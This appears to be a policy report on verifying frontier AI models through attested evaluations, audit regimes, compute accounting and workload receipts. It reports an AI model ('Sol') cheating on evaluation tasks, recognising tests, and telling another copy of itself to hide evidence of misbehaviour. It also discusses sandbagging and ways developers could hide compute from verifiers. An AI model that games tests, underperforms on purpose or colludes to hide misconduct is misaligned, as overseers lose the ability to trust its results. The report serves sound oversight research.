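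A signed statement that "the model with this hash scored 11.3 hours" would be true but could badly mislead anyone who didn't know the scoring rule. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so the record has to include those too.

### An attested evaluation, step by step

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in checking another party's evaluation: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having a test that works. Hardware attestation can help with the first two. An attested evaluation of M could proceed as follows.

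1. *Fix the model and the configuration.* The developer registers M's weight hash. Both sides agree on a manifest that lists hashes of the harness, prompts, tools and safety filters, and states the sampling settings and the compute allowed for each task. The manifest also fixes the test code and the scoring rule. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which concerns public agencies that use AI to judge grant applications, proposes signing such a manifest in advance and storing it in a public log, so that nobody can later change what counted as the correct configuration.
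2. *Load the secrets.* A trusted execution environment (TEE) starts up and signs a report on its own software. Once both sides have checked the report, the developer sends M's weights and the tester sends the questions, each encrypted so that the other side can't read them.
3. *Record any conversion.* If M is too large for the TEE, the code inside can make a version with lower numerical precision and sign a record that links the two hashes. In *Attestable Audits*, this record is meant to justify treating the smaller version's result as a valid approximation for the full model.
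4. *Run the test.* The TEE runs M in a sandbox, which prevents the model or the test code from interfering with the measurements.
5. *Sign and publish the score.* The signature covers the weight hash, the manifest, the questions' hash, the score and the date.
6. *Connect the score to the service.* Each public server hashes the weights it loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log. It can then sign every answer together with M's audit result.
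7. *Set an expiry date.* The result lapses on that date, or earlier if one of the agreed triggers for re-evaluation occurs.

The last two steps have to cover the configuration as well as the weights, although parts of the configuration may be secret. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) suggests that the owner of a private system prompt publish a commitment to it. An auditor can then check that the prompt in a signed report matches the commitment, without reading the prompt itself.

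A capability claim about M needs an expiry date even if M's developer never changes anything. Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 improved when OpenAI enabled two settings in the harness, and anyone who builds a better harness for M could similarly show that an old score underestimates what M can do. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They suggest annual or six-monthly reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and continuous automated monitoring for changes to a model's configuration.

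The signed record of the conversion proves that the smaller version came from M, but it doesn't prove that the smaller version is equally capable. The *Attestable Audits* prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, which answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test. The 16-bit version, which ran on a GPU outside the TEE, answered 58.9% correctly. Most of that difference probably comes from the rounding and a shorter context. A difference of this size could change the result for a model near a threshold.

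The prototype was also slow and expensive because it used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU, and produced about 2 tokens per second instead of 202. According to the paper, a version on GPUs with confidential computing could cut the overhead to about five times.

A more basic problem with the design is that only a single overall score leaves the TEE. This protects the questions, but METR discovered Sol's cheating by examining what the model had done in individual tasks. If METR had received only a total, it could not have known that the same runs could be read as either 11.3 hours or 270 hours. An attested evaluation therefore needs a way to inspect the transcripts. The tester could read them inside a secured room, or both sides could approve a program that looks for cheating and reports how much it found.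 If the record also included a hash of the transcripts, a later auditor could rescore the same runs under a different rule.

### Above and below a threshold

Attestation is most useful for showing that a model is *above* a capability threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack from start to finish. If M does so once in an attested test, the developer can't plausibly reply that the testers had the wrong model. The testers still have to confirm that M did the task rather than finding the answer in the test's files. One success is less conclusive when the threshold involves judgement, as with the companies' own thresholds, which depend on how much a model would help someone cause severe harm.

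To show that M is *below* the threshold, testers have to rule out every practical way of getting it to succeed. The easiest part is accounting for chance. If M fails all 60 tasks in a test, its true success rate is probably below 5%, because the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the number of tasks. But at a 5% success rate, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A regulator worried about attackers who try repeatedly would need far more than 60 failures.

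The calculation also assumes that the testers used good elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. Brundage and colleagues say that estimating an upper limit on risk depends on testing versions of a system without its safeguards, because they might fail. They also say that greater assurance will probably require deeper access, which could include access to a model's internal calculations or permission to fine-tune it.

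A signed record can give some evidence about elicitation if it includes results at several levels of effort. In the Standard harness, Astra's score was still rising at the highest setting, from 54.8% to 59.3% and then 62.7%, which suggests that the test had not reached the model's limit. The Provider Adapter results confirm this. If M's score levelled off well below the threshold as its compute budget grew, the claim that M is below the threshold would be more convincing, though a better harness might still change the result.

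METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on its time-horizon measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no model in the family reached even High, the level below Critical. METR's published conclusion is compatible with that claim but doesn't independently confirm it.

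### Models that recognise a test

A claim that a model is below a threshold also depends on the model performing as well as it can when tested. The most direct recent evidence on this comes from the same evaluation of Sol, in which METR saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". A leading model could therefore tell, at least sometimes, that it was being tested. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including some in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

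This doesn't show that Sol deliberately underperformed. The cheating that METR describes would have raised Sol's scores, and METR designed its tests to measure capability more than the model's intentions. *Attestable Audits* cites research by van der Weij and colleagues on models that intentionally underperform in evaluations, so testers have reason to look for the behaviour. But the evidence that Sol could recognise a test is much stronger than the evidence that it hid a dangerous ability from its testers.

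METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It gives OpenAI credit for monitoring internal use extensively and for not training against the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR says it would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It considers it impossible to check for this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

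Attestation can't reveal underperformance either, because a model that holds back still gets a correctly signed low score. MIRI says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that solving the security and identification problems wouldn't fix this. A regulator should therefore accept "below the threshold" only as an expert judgement made on a stated date, supported by a record of how the model's capabilities were elicited and by access to its reasoning.

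### Who could run the checks

METR had more access to Sol than the public did. OpenAI provided what it described as the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. But METR reached the models through an API, so it relied on OpenAI's statement that the checkpoint was final. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight.

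Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company, could see more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed them in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hosting evaluators doesn't by itself oblige anyone to check whether the tested weights match those on the public servers. Evaluators with access to both could easily check, so the written terms of their access will matter a great deal.

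Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the annual audits begin a year later. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are the policies developers publish for managing catastrophic risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit includes the developer's internal controls. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

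This audit checks whether a company follows its own framework and the law; it does not include new tests of the company's models. If the framework promises that the company evaluates the exact weights it releases, the auditor would have reason to check that it does. Otherwise, the audit could be entirely favourable without anyone having compared the evaluated weights with the released ones.

California has regulated the auditors instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and sign a statement that they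 followed the law. These rules make it harder for M's developer to hire a friendly auditor, but they don't determine what an auditor has to examine.

Brundage and colleagues come closest to requiring an identity check. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Scheme | Must the auditor confirm that the tested model is the deployed one? |
|---|---|
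| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Hosting evaluators does not in itself require it |
| Illinois audits | Not among the duties the law firms describe |
| California registry | Not among the duties in the bill's official digest |
| Assurance Level 1: a few weeks or months, mostly through an API | No; the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements |
| Assurance Level 2: months of work, with internal records and interviews | Yes |
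| Assurance Level 3: several years, with full access to the models | Yes, with continuous monitoring for changes |
| Assurance Level 4: continuous checks designed to detect deliberate deception | Yes, using hardware attestation |

Level 1 is the best current practice, and METR's work on Sol resembles it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a Level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a Level 2 audit $1 million or more. At Level 2 the auditor would confirm the model's identity with statistical signatures, similar to the tests that compare text samples, repeat some of the company's own evaluations, and investigate whether the model underperforms. Level 2 still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so the auditor could miss a careful substitution. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered Level 3 at least very difficult and Level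 4 infeasible.

Even so, they want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon. Illinois could move towards that level without changing its law. Skadden reports that auditors there must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, so if checking a model's identity became an accepted practice, an auditor who skipped it would have to explain why.

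## Accounting for the compute of AI data centres

A verifier would learn a great deal about M from replayed training records, an attested test result and a matching hash on the public servers, but would not learn what else the developer's chips had done. Compute accounting compares the work the chips could have done with the declared work that the verifier has checked. If the checked work accounts for nearly all the chip time, too little remains for a second large model.

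### The balance

The usual unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip active for one hour. The balance is:

unaccounted remainder = active chip-hours − chip-hours credited to verified work

If all of the developer's 20,000 chips are active throughout the 90 days, they supply 43.2 million chip-hours. The verifier subtracts the chip-hours used to train M, to answer customers with M, and to do any other declared work it has checked. The remainder limits how much hidden work was possible. A large remainder does not prove cheating, because inefficient work and measurement errors also produce one.

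Scher and Thiergart describe the same procedure from the data centre's side. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and then argues that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation.

The term "compute accounting" also has an older meaning. Baker and colleagues note that Heim and others used it in 2024 for estimating how much compute one customer consumed on a particular cluster. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* still uses it this way. A cloud company collects its allocation and billing records for a customer, calculates the compute of each job, adds up the jobs and checks the total against the hours it billed. If it cannot measure utilisation, it assumes a default value or infers the compute from power consumption.

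A customer who rented 2,315 of these chips for 90 days would get the same bill whether it used them to train M or a secret model of the same size. A verifier accounting for the compute therefore also has to establish what it was used for.

Measuring the supply of chip-hours is the easier part. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the power supply to each server, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. If the meters show that 2,000 chips stood idle all quarter, the verifier can subtract 4.3 million chip-hours from the supply.

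### Utilisation and repeated operations

Chip-hours measure time, so converting them into the operations counted by declarations and legal thresholds requires the chips' utilisation, which outsiders cannot easily observe. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the code. It can vary widely even for one model. The chip's calculating speed limits how fast the model reads a prompt, but when the model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

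The verifier also has to know whether it is counting *model operations* or *hardware operations*. Model operations are those the calculation requires, each counted once. Hardware operations are all those the chip executes, including repeated calculations. Repetition is common in training because recalculating an intermediate result can be more efficient than storing it and fetching it from memory.

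Training M takes six model operations per parameter per token, two of which process the token. If the chips repeat those two, they perform eight hardware operations. The training run then takes 9 × 10^24 model operations but 1.2 × 10^25 hardware operations. On 2,315 chips over 90 days, model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is 50% and hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) is 67%.

The European threshold counts only model operations, but a power meter responds to all the operations the chips perform. A verifier who counted them all as model operations could wrongly conclude that M exceeded the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

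### Three ways to credit declared work

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to account for a data centre's compute. All three require the verifier to confirm the declared work first, for example by rerunning samples of it.

| Method | How the verifier measures the total | How it credits declared work |
|---|---|---|
| A: assume efficient execution | Active chip-hours | Declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU) |
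| B: estimate operations from power | Hardware operations, inferred from measured power | Declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
| C: match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours whose measurements match those expected from verified work |

#### Assuming efficient execution

One of the developer's chips can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, M's training earns:

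9 × 10^24 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 5.0 million chip-hours

The verifier deliberately assumes a high utilisation. If it assumed 40% and the developer achieved 50%, it would attribute 6.25 million chip-hours to work that took 5.0 million. The developer could use the other 1.25 million chip-hours for anything, and the account would still balance.

If the assumed utilisation is high, honest developers bear the burden of errors instead. If M's training ran at 40% utilisation, it used 6.25 million chip-hours, but the assumption accounts for only 5.0 million. An honest developer would then have to explain the other 1.25 million chip-hours, enough for 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training at 50% utilisation.

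The method is therefore only as accurate as the verifier's estimate of the highest utilisation anyone could achieve. The verifier could base this estimate on similar workloads and clusters or on a theoretical model of the chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that significant error may remain. The verifier could also help an inefficient developer reach the assumed utilisation and pay compensation for the cost, though between rival states this would mean giving the other side better technology.

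The verifier also needs to check the chips' peak speed. A manufacturer helping the developer could understate it, which would lead the verifier to credit every declared job with too many chip-hours. The verifier could compare the chips with known ones, or open some and scan their circuits.

#### Estimating operations from power

A chip uses more electricity when it works harder, so a verifier could estimate its operations from a power meter:

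hardware operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is the measured power in watts, and E is the chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule. The integral gives the total number of operations over the period.

This method gives the wrong result if the verifier gets the chip's efficiency, E, wrong. Efficiency depends on the chip's clock speed, the precision of the numbers, how often the chip fetches data from memory, and how warm and worn it is. As the clock speed increases, power rises faster than computing speed. Baker and colleagues think a verifier might be able to model these effects accurately for a known workload, but not necessarily for an unknown one. The same power reading could correspond to different numbers of operations depending on whether the chip was training a model or serving one.

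The ratio of HFU to MFU is another source of error. Suppose the verifier assumes that no operations were repeated and sets the ratio at 1. If M's developer repeated a third as many operations as the model needed, 3 × 10^24 hardware operations would be unaccounted for, although the developer had done nothing wrong. If the verifier instead assumed a ratio of 4/3 and the developer repeated nothing, the developer could hide the same number of operations.

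A rule could prohibit repeated operations during training, but this would make training much less efficient. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations, so power measurements suit it better than training.

Replay should also help with the power method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites a study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham in which the limit on hidden compute calculated from power draw becomes much tighter once the verifier can rerun the declared work.

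A verifier can't simply combine the strictest versions of the efficiency and power methods for training, because their assumptions usually conflict. One assumes that the developer trained as efficiently as possible and the other that it repeated no calculations, but the most efficient training usually repeats some.

#### Matching physical signatures

A workload's physical signature is the pattern it produces over time in measurements taken from outside the chip, such as the power the chip draws or the data it exchanges with other chips. The verifier records the signature of verified work, then credits the chip-hours in which the developer's chips show the same pattern. The verifier doesn't have to convert the measurements into a number of operations.

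The method needs a trustworthy example of each signature. The verifier could produce one by running the work on its own chips of the same type, but the manufacturer might have altered those chips to give misleading results. Baker and colleagues also suggest that an operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours without changing its signature. The verifier would then credit hours that the declared work didn't need. Nobody has established whether this is practical, but it matters a great deal because the method credits chip-hours without checking how much work was done in them.

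Kimpson tested a simpler form of signature matching on one Nvidia H200 chip, using 23.4 hours of recordings of the current it drew. His detector learned only from declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and idling. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. When he ran it continuously, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

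The results depended heavily on the example recordings. The detector used one set to learn what declared work looked like and another to decide how unusual a signal had to be to raise an alarm. When both sets left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. When only the first set left it out, the alarm threshold rose to accommodate idle time, and the detector missed nearly all the training while raising no false alarms.

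An inspector could detect the second problem by running known training on the chip. The working detector flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Kimpson also recommends that verifiers supervise the original recordings and spread them over several days. In a separate check, a detector based on examples recorded within a few minutes on one day raised alarms on 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

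The experiment used one small model with 168 million parameters. A company serving dozens of models would need example recordings of every kind of declared work, and Kimpson did not test how the cost or error rate would grow. The detector also responds to any undeclared work, and its alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran programs unrelated to AI.

Non-AI programs complicate all three methods, because companies also use AI chips for tasks like scientific simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest moving this work to other chips, or checking it by methods designed for it. Some non-AI results, such as those of cryptocurrency mining, are easy to check. If the work isn't secret, the developer could show it to the verifier. Otherwise, the compute it used remains unaccounted for.

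### The balance for the example developer

Suppose the verifier uses the efficiency method and has confirmed enough inference to earn 36 million chip-hours.

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Supply from 20,000 chips over 90 days | 43.2 million |
| Credit for training M, at 50% utilisation | 5.0 million |
| Credit for verified inference | 36.0 million |
| Unaccounted remainder | 2.2 million (5%) |

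The remainder is equivalent to about 1,000 chips running full time for the quarter. At 50% utilisation, they could do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, well below the European threshold of 10^25. If the figures in the table are right, the developer did not train a second model above the threshold on these chips during the quarter.

However, a hidden training run can continue into the next quarter. If the same remainder went unexplained each quarter, the run could reach about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP within three quarters. A verifier that reset the account each quarter would record three acceptable results and miss the violation. The verifier therefore has to carry the remainder forward until the developer explains it.

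The developer may have a good explanation. If M's training ran at 40% utilisation, that would account for 1.25 million of the 2.2 million chip-hours. If the trusted cluster has the same chips and network as the developer's, the verifier could help confirm this by timing the training segments it replays and comparing the result with the utilisation it assumed. Baker and colleagues list other responses to an ambiguous finding, including asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation and temporarily pausing the chips.

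Inference is the largest item in the account and the largest potential source of error. Suppose the verifier credited 36 million chip-hours to inference by assuming that the chips ran at 10% utilisation. If they actually ran at 12%, the same answers would have needed only 30 million chip-hours, and the remainder would grow from 2.2 million to 8.2 million. The extra 6 million would be enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training at 50% utilisation, so an error of two percentage points in the assumed inference utilisation could hide the training of a model above the European threshold.

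Utilisation is particularly hard to estimate for inference because it changes with the length of prompts and answers, and with how many customers the chips serve at once. An operator may also accept low utilisation so that the service answers quickly. The verifier would probably need a separate utilisation figure for each kind of traffic, and a record of how much of each kind the chips handled.

### Why the same percentage error is worse for a large fleet

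A 5% remainder may sound small, but the threshold is a fixed number of operations and doesn't grow with the developer's fleet. With ten times as many chips and ten times as much declared work, the same percentage gives a very different result:

| | 20,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply in 90 days | 43.2 million chip-hours | 432 million chip-hours |
| Remainder of about 5% | 2.2 million | 22 million |
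| Training possible in the remainder each quarter | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | About 227 days | About 23 days |
| Largest remainder that rules out a run of 10^25 FLOP in the quarter | 12.9% | 1.3% |

In one quarter, the larger fleet could train a model using four times the compute of the European threshold without exceeding the 5% remainder. Within three quarters, it could train one above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. To give the same assurance for both fleets, the verifier would have to measure the larger fleet's compute ten times as accurately.

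Independent errors would partly cancel out. If the larger fleet consisted of ten clusters, each with an independent random error of 2.2 million chip-hours, the combined error would typically be about 7 million, not 22 million. But the efficiency method depends most on its assumption about utilisation, and an error in that assumption would affect all the clusters in the same direction, so it wouldn't average out.

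More sensors would reduce some of the error. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's power use, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip would be more accurate but could require millions of devices, some of which would have to fit inside existing servers. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification from outside the chips is probably best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute. The share that rules can tolerate will shrink as chips and algorithms improve.

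Scher and Thiergart propose a different way to make the remainder less dangerous: the verifier could physically limit the data that flows in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. Each group's connection would carry the text that inference needs but would be too slow for chips in different groups to train one model together efficiently. A remainder spread over 200,000 chips would then be little use for a large training run. Imposing the limits would require physical access to the chips and some hardware changes, but no access to the developer's code.

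### Telling training from inference

A verifier could also narrow the possibilities by finding out what kind of work the chips did during the unexplained hours. If it could show that 2.0 million of the 2.2 million chip-hours were inference, the remaining 0.2 million would allow only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP of training.

Training repeats a recognisable cycle in which the chip processes some data, works out how the model's weights should change, and then updates them. Power draw drops briefly during the update because it makes relatively light use of the chip's calculating units. Inference involves only the data processing.

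*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether this rhythm is visible from outside. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier first separated AI from non-AI traces, then training from inference. For models it had not been trained on, it chose the correct category of the three 97% of the time. Most of the useful information was at low frequencies, so cheaper and slower recording equipment worked nearly as well.

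A probe needs physical access to every server. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) instead used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, sometimes with eight chips working together. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was still more than 90% accurate on another, but one trained on consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

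These readings are easy to collect and do not reveal the model or its data, but they pass through the operator's own software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that someone with full control of the computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method needs chips that prevent such tampering if the operator owns the hardware. Monfared and colleagues suggest giving a chip tasks of known difficulty and timing its replies, which are slower when the chip is busy with other work. This might show how busy the chip is without relying on its counters, but they offer it as a rough indicator, not proof.

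Even an accurate classifier can leave a substantial error in an account of this size. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. At that rate, it would label 1.1 million of the developer's 36 million verified inference hours as training, half the size of the remainder. A verifier would need to combine many readings before treating a label as a reason for an inspection.

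A single meter for the whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every server. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this cycle even when its speed drifts. The method detected at least 96% of openly run training in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second.

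All of those recordings were simulated, because the researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility. The simulation's model of training uses published measurements, but the researchers created its model of inference themselves, and nobody has checked that model against real power data. Regular workloads other than training, including some kinds of large-scale inference, can produce a similar cycle.

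When operators tried to hide training, the detectors in these studies caught from less than half to nearly all of it, depending on the disguise and the detector. But many disguises made the training slower or less efficient.

The single-chip tests do not show that a probe would work when many chips share one power supply, or that a detector would recognise the training of a frontier model across thousands of chips. They are also weak evidence for building-level monitoring, which relies on a different signal. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed power draw by only about 0.4% on one busy chip. In their simulated data centre, they assume a drop of about 30% whenever the chips pause to exchange results, which a chip working alone never does.

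Classifying the unexplained hours as inference does not fully account for them either. The chips may have been serving an undeclared model to the developer's own staff, or generating private training data, which counts towards the European threshold. Generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning is also inference. Baker and colleagues therefore treat workload classification as a supplement to the compute account. To account for an hour, the verifier has to know which model ran as well as what kind of work it did. Receipts that identify the weights are meant to show which model ran.

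### Finding undeclared data centres

The account covers only the chips the verifier knows about. With another 2,315 chips at a secret site, the developer could train a second model of M's size in 90 days, and the account for the declared 20,000 chips could still balance.

A register listing the owner and location of each AI chip is one way to prevent this. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Inspectors would count the chips that exist when the register begins, then follow new ones from the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples of chips until the end of their lives. Chips sold before the register began would be the hardest to find. Future chips could report their approximate location by measuring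 how long messages take to reach servers around the world. As with attestation, a stolen private key would defeat this.

Supply-chain records can reveal chips that are missing from the register. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres, and asking banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. Older chips and chips made domestically would not appear in new import records.

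Public information reveals much more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it identified house only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for sites large enough to confirm from public sources, so inspectors with legal powers should do better. Even so, a worldwide register that missed 1% of these chips would leave out about 200,000, ten times the example developer's fleet.

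Satellite images and energy data work best for large sites. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, and infrared images can show the heat it releases. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so 2,315 chips would need only about 3 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a site just big enough to train M would not be among them. If a rule covers smaller sites, inspectors have to consider more ordinary buildings.

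Some sites might also be hard to see from above. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether monitors could detect undersea data centres, and that it was unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale frontier training requires. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building them, so a developer who hired one would give more people the chance to report the project.

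Whistleblowers could include construction workers, suppliers and maintenance staff as well as AI researchers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to a private office run by the verifier, so that the employer can't tell who has reported something. Wasil and colleagues suggest legal protection and financial rewards, as in the American programme for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

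A whistleblower programme, unlike satellite images, could still work if the developer spread its chips over many small sites. But a small, loyal team might keep the sites secret, and such a team will become easier to assemble as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

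## Joining model attestations to the compute account

The example developer's account attributes 36 million of its 43.2 million chip-hours to inference, but the verifier can check that figure only if it knows which model produced the output. At two FLOP per active parameter, M needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. At 20% utilisation, 36 million chip-hours deliver about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 130 trillion tokens from M. The same chip-hours would be enough for only 13 trillion tokens from a model with ten times as many active parameters.

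### Why the account needs the model's identity

A developer could exploit this by serving a smaller model under M's name. Suppose a model with 10^10 active parameters, a tenth of M's, generated the 130 trillion tokens at the same utilisation. This would take 3.6 million chip-hours, but a verifier who believed that M generated the tokens would count 36 million. The developer could use the other 32.4 million for 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training at 50% utilisation, nearly six times the European threshold, and the account would still balance.

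To add up the compute, the verifier needs only the model's size and architecture. A fine-tuned copy of M uses as much compute per token as M does, so the account would balance whichever of the two was running. The verifier needs the weight hash to identify which models ran. In practice, needing only the size and architecture for the compute account saves little work, because the verifier would probably confirm the size by replaying answers, which requires the weights.

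### Why attestation needs the account

A workload receipt is a signed record of which weights and code a set of chips ran, when, and for how much compute. Suppose 17,685 of the developer's chips issue valid receipts for M all quarter, and the other 2,315 issue none. Those 2,315 chips could train a second model of M's size in 90 days. Every receipt would still be true, so examining the receipts more closely would not reveal the second model.

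The verifier would need a compute account even if chips had to report everything they did. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot, if nobody could switch it off, might force a chip to sign a certificate for every job, so that the developer could not delete certificates or avoid creating them. The verifier could then do without power meters, but it would still need a list of all the chips and would have to check that each one had reported for every hour. This is a compute account that uses the chips' own reports instead of meter readings. It fails if the developer can break the chips' security, so a separate meter is useful as a second source.

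### The joint ledger

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how receipts could be added together. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, a combined receipt can give the total, X + Y + Z, or show only that the total is below some limit. Receipts can also show that no training run above the limit took place in a data centre, if the verified jobs add up to its full capacity and none of them contributed to such a run.

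A ledger that combined these receipts with replay and metering could work as follows:

1. *Register the models.* The verifier records each approved model's weight hash, size, verified training compute and test results.
2. *Issue receipts.* Every job produces a receipt that names the chips, the weight hash, the code, the start and end times, and the compute. It also includes hashes of the inputs and outputs, so the developer can't alter them later.
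3. *Check the hashes.* Each receipt must name a registered model that is within its threshold. A training receipt names both the starting weights and the new weights, and the compute total carries over from one to the other.
4. *Replay a random sample.* The verifier chooses the sample only after the developer has submitted all the receipts.
5. *Add up the chip-hours.* The verifier credits each job with the time it needed at an efficient speed, which may be less than the receipt claims, and checks that no chip-hour counts twice.
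6. *Compare the sum with the meters.*
7. *Apply a rule to the remainder.* The rule states how much unexplained compute the verifier will accept, and what happens above that amount.

Receipts of this kind would also fill a gap in M's training transcript, which leaves out the compute spent generating private training data. If a model on the same chips wrote some of M's training text, the receipt for that job would include a hash of the text, and the verifier could add the job's compute to M's total. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might still hide compute in inputs that it presents as ordinary training data, but they think this problem can probably be solved.

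### One quarter in the ledger

Suppose the developer trains M on all 20,000 chips for the first 250 hours of the quarter and serves it for the remaining 1,910 hours. The meters show every chip active throughout.

| Entry | Chip-hours | The verifier's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training M | 5.0 million | Replay matches, and M enters the register at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Inference with M's hash | 36.0 million | The sample matches |
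| Work with an unregistered hash | 1.4 million | No credit yet |
| Active time without receipts | 0.8 million | No credit |
| Metered total | 43.2 million | |

The two uncredited entries total 2.2 million chip-hours, the 5% that the verifier could not explain from the compute account alone. The developer says the unregistered hash belongs to a copy of M that it fine-tuned on 2 × 10^10 tokens for its own staff. It gives the weights to the trusted cluster, and replay confirms the claim. The verifier can now credit the 1.4 million chip-hours under that hash, because they did not hide a large training run. But the staff used a model that nobody had registered or tested, which may break the rules.

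The hash on the receipts revealed this copy. Compute accounting would not have found it, because the fine-tuning took only about 6,700 chip-hours and the copy uses the same compute per token as M.

The 0.8 million chip-hours without receipts could deliver 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training at 50% utilisation. That is far too little to train a model above the European threshold from scratch, but the developer has M's weights, and M is only about 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. The developer could have spent 0.55 million chip-hours training M past the threshold and the other 0.25 million using the resulting model. The rule for the remainder therefore has to compare the unexplained compute with the gap between the threshold and the largest model the developer could have started from.

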